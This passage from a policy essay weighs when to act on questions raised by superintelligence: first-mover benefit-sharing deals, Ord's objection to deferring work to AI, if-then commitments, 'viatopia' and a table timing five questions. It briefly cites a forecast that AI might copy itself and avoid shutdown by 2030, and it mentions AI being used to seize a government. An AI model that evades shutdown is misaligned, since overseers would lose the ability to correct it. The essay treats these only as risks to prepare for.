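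The most interesting exception is a deal that people can make only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose each side values a share *s* of the world's future resources at √*s*, so that the first part of the share matters most. A certain 20% is then worth 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.20. Under a deal that gives the winner 80% and the loser 20%, a country that puts its chance of winning at *w* prefers the deal if

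$$w\sqrt{0.8} + (1-w)\sqrt{0.2} > w$$

which is true as long as *w* is below about 81%. Once a country is more confident than that, it prefers to take its chances, and after it has won it has no selfish reason to share at all. The opportunity can therefore vanish well before anyone has superintelligence, simply because one side's lead has become obvious. Waiting for better evidence about who is ahead would destroy the reason for the deal.

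Such a deal also needs a way to make the winner keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this would be very hard, though they hope AI could help verify and enforce agreements. The loser would gain little from a treaty that the winner could ignore, so the fact that a deal is possible only now doesn't show that people can make it work.

### Whether later work makes today's work redundant

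In a comment on the Forethought post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord accepted that there would be little point in working on a question today if AI were certain to do more than a hundred times as much work on it before anyone needed the answer. But he objected that this might not be certain. If later AI work makes today's work redundant with probability *p*, today's work keeps roughly a fraction 1 − *p* of its value, so a 90% chance of redundancy leaves about a tenth.

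Ord thought halving would often be too little to change what someone should work on, because the best project on a late-stage problem may easily be more than twice as good as the best project on an early one. He therefore treated the timing of a question as one factor among several, whereas Forethought had used it more like a filter.

He applied the same reasoning to the whole field. If the value of each extra unit of work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done, the best division of effort gives each equally important question an amount of work proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose 30 researchers are divided between two such questions, and AI has no chance of making the first redundant but a 50% chance of making the second redundant. Then 20 should work on the first and 10 on the second. If the chance for the second is 90%, the split is about 27 and 3. That is much more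 late-stage work than the few low-effort checks Forethought had recommended.

The reply from Forethought's side agreed with the mathematics but not with how Ord used it. It argued that work on a late-stage question matters mainly if AI help fails to arrive, so researchers should ask how much they could achieve in that world. Such a world would probably be in worse shape, and the reply left open whether people today have more or less influence over it. People might also do more good by making AI help more likely to arrive in time.

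Ord also thought it was hard to get *p* above 90% for most questions. The reply disputed this, arguing that an enormous amount of progress would make some kinds of research very easy. It suggested that people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

People may not settle a question in time even when they are able to think it through. For example, the countries that agreed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the Moon landing, did not clearly settle whether companies may own what they mine in space.

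Ord answered that even AIs that were excellent researchers might not help. Outsiders might have no access to them, people might need the answers early enough to persuade others, or AI might become excellent at engineering before it was good at philosophy. The events of 2026 suggest he was right to worry, since Anthropic had stronger systems than the public did and AI was much better at mathematics than at open-ended research. At present, 90% confidence looks reasonable for technical questions whose answers people can check, but too high for questions about values and institutions.

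Both sides can support work that makes useful AI help arrive sooner, because its value is clear without a forecast of the 2040s. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2025, American and British officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. New security rules and some training could shorten the delay before governments benefit from AI advice.

### If-then commitments

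People who disagree about whether a danger is real can still agree in advance on what to do if a milestone shows that it is. Karnofsky has recommended that AI companies make such if-then commitments. For example, a company could promise that if one of its models becomes able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will not release that model until it has safeguards that prevent this.

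An if-then commitment has a low expected cost for a sceptic, because she doesn't expect to have to keep it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the concerned group gave 25%. Both groups could promise to support $10 billion of safety measures if this happened, without first settling their argument about extinction. The sceptics would expect to pay $100 million and the concerned group $2.5 billion.

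MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to space. Countries could agree to restrictions on claiming resources beyond Earth that take effect only if AI starts a rapid acceleration of research or the space economy grows to 1% of the size of Earth's. They also suggest agreeing on a definite sign that the acceleration has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance may look too modest to justify a response.

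If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept rising at the rate the company estimates for February to August 2026, it would reach half by about February 2027. Leading research is not quite the same as doing it, so this is only a rough guide to how soon AI could be doing half the work. A government that waited until then to start drafting its response might well not finish before the takeoff ends.

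The "then" part therefore has to be ready before the "if" happens. Drafting two laws takes much less effort than dealing with the effects of passing the wrong one. In the toy case, suppose the milestone usually comes too late because people need a long time to respond. If preparing both policies in advance lowers the payoff by 1 but cuts *r* from 0.7 to 0.1, the net payoff is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, which is better than any other option at *r* = 0.7.

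Commitments can also fail because the company that made the promise may be the only one able to tell whether the milestone has been reached, and may be most tempted to break the promise when it has. In 2026, a commitment on AI research at Anthropic would have depended on evidence the company had redacted. Commitments like these need some penalty for breaking them and independent evaluators with access to unreleased systems.

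### A cheap first look

Even when the Forethought researchers would leave a question until later, they recommend doing a small amount of work on it now, partly in case they are wrong that it can wait. For example, someone might spend a week working out when the question is likely to become urgent and which decisions in the meantime would be hard to reverse. That week would be well spent if it showed that the question was likely to become urgent next year.

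A commenter on the post adds that people who have done some of the work will find it easier to hand over to AI. An employer who has done a job is better at hiring for it, because she knows what good work looks like. Someone who has worked on taxes or treaties should likewise be better at judging an AI system's proposals for them.

Forethought's researchers also make an exception for work on basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is when it consists of many copies working together. They suspect AI may be able to do a great deal of research with existing concepts before it is good at inventing better ones. This is plausible, but also a convenient belief for people who enjoy conceptual work. One commenter doubted that such work deserved priority, since it is slow and hard to evaluate.

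### Aiming for a good intermediate state

People who can't foresee the best society may still be able to say what would help them find it. MacAskill's Forethought essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* calls an intermediate state of society "viatopia" if it is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

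MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. A utopian designs an ideal society and aims for it, but later generations have repeatedly found earlier utopias appalling. The opposite approach, which Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. It fits his view that nobody can predict the course of history. MacAskill sympathises with Popper but thinks people will face too many huge problems at once during the transition to superintelligence. They will need a way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

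He suggests that a viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep a wide range of futures possible and let better arguments win over time.

This requires much less foresight than planning a utopia. Someone who has no idea how people should own machines in 2100 can still object to an arrangement that would let today's owners rule forever, because no one could then correct a mistake. Freeman's question then becomes more manageable, because people would have to make sure that no set of owners becomes impossible to remove, rather than find the right owners for all time.

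But the goals of a viatopia can conflict. MacAskill wants it to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, and a constitution that is hard to overturn may also be hard to improve. He defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, but nobody could calculate whether a real society meets that standard. One reader also objected that if people could agree on where they wanted to go, they would have agreed already. The idea is more useful for comparing a reversible policy with an irreversible one than for judging whether a society is a viatopia.

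### Five questions sorted

The table applies these arguments to five questions. "Later" means after a cheap first look.

| Question | When to answer it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who outside an AI company may examine its unreleased systems? | Now | Without access, nobody else can tell when a milestone has arrived. |
| What should stop a small group from using AI to seize a government? | Now | AI of intermediate ability may be enough, and nobody yet knows who would gain by weakening the rules. |
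| Who may claim minerals in asteroids? | Now | Countries may soon agree on rules that last for decades. |
| How high should a tax on capital be when machines do most of the work? | Later | The right rate depends on facts that economists can't yet measure. |
| What contracts should superintelligent AI agents be able to sign? | Later | Nobody has seen such agents or the legal system they would live under. |

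Asteroids belong in the "now" group only because of the expected treaties. If countries delayed those treaties by ten years, most of the details could wait too. Deciding how to divide up other star systems can wait in any case, although MacAskill and Moorhouse would like a new treaty to require wide international consent before anyone sends a mission there. Such a rule would prevent an early race without anyone having to decide now how to divide them.

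The tax is the hardest of these to time. A rate chosen in 2026 would be little better than a guess. But a government has to know who owns the assets before it can tax them, and rich owners would have more power to resist the tax after most people had stopped earning wages. Legislators could start now to record who owns AI companies and data centres, and decide in principle that people without capital will get a share of the income. They could set the rate once labour's share of income begins to fall, if they still have the power to collect the tax.
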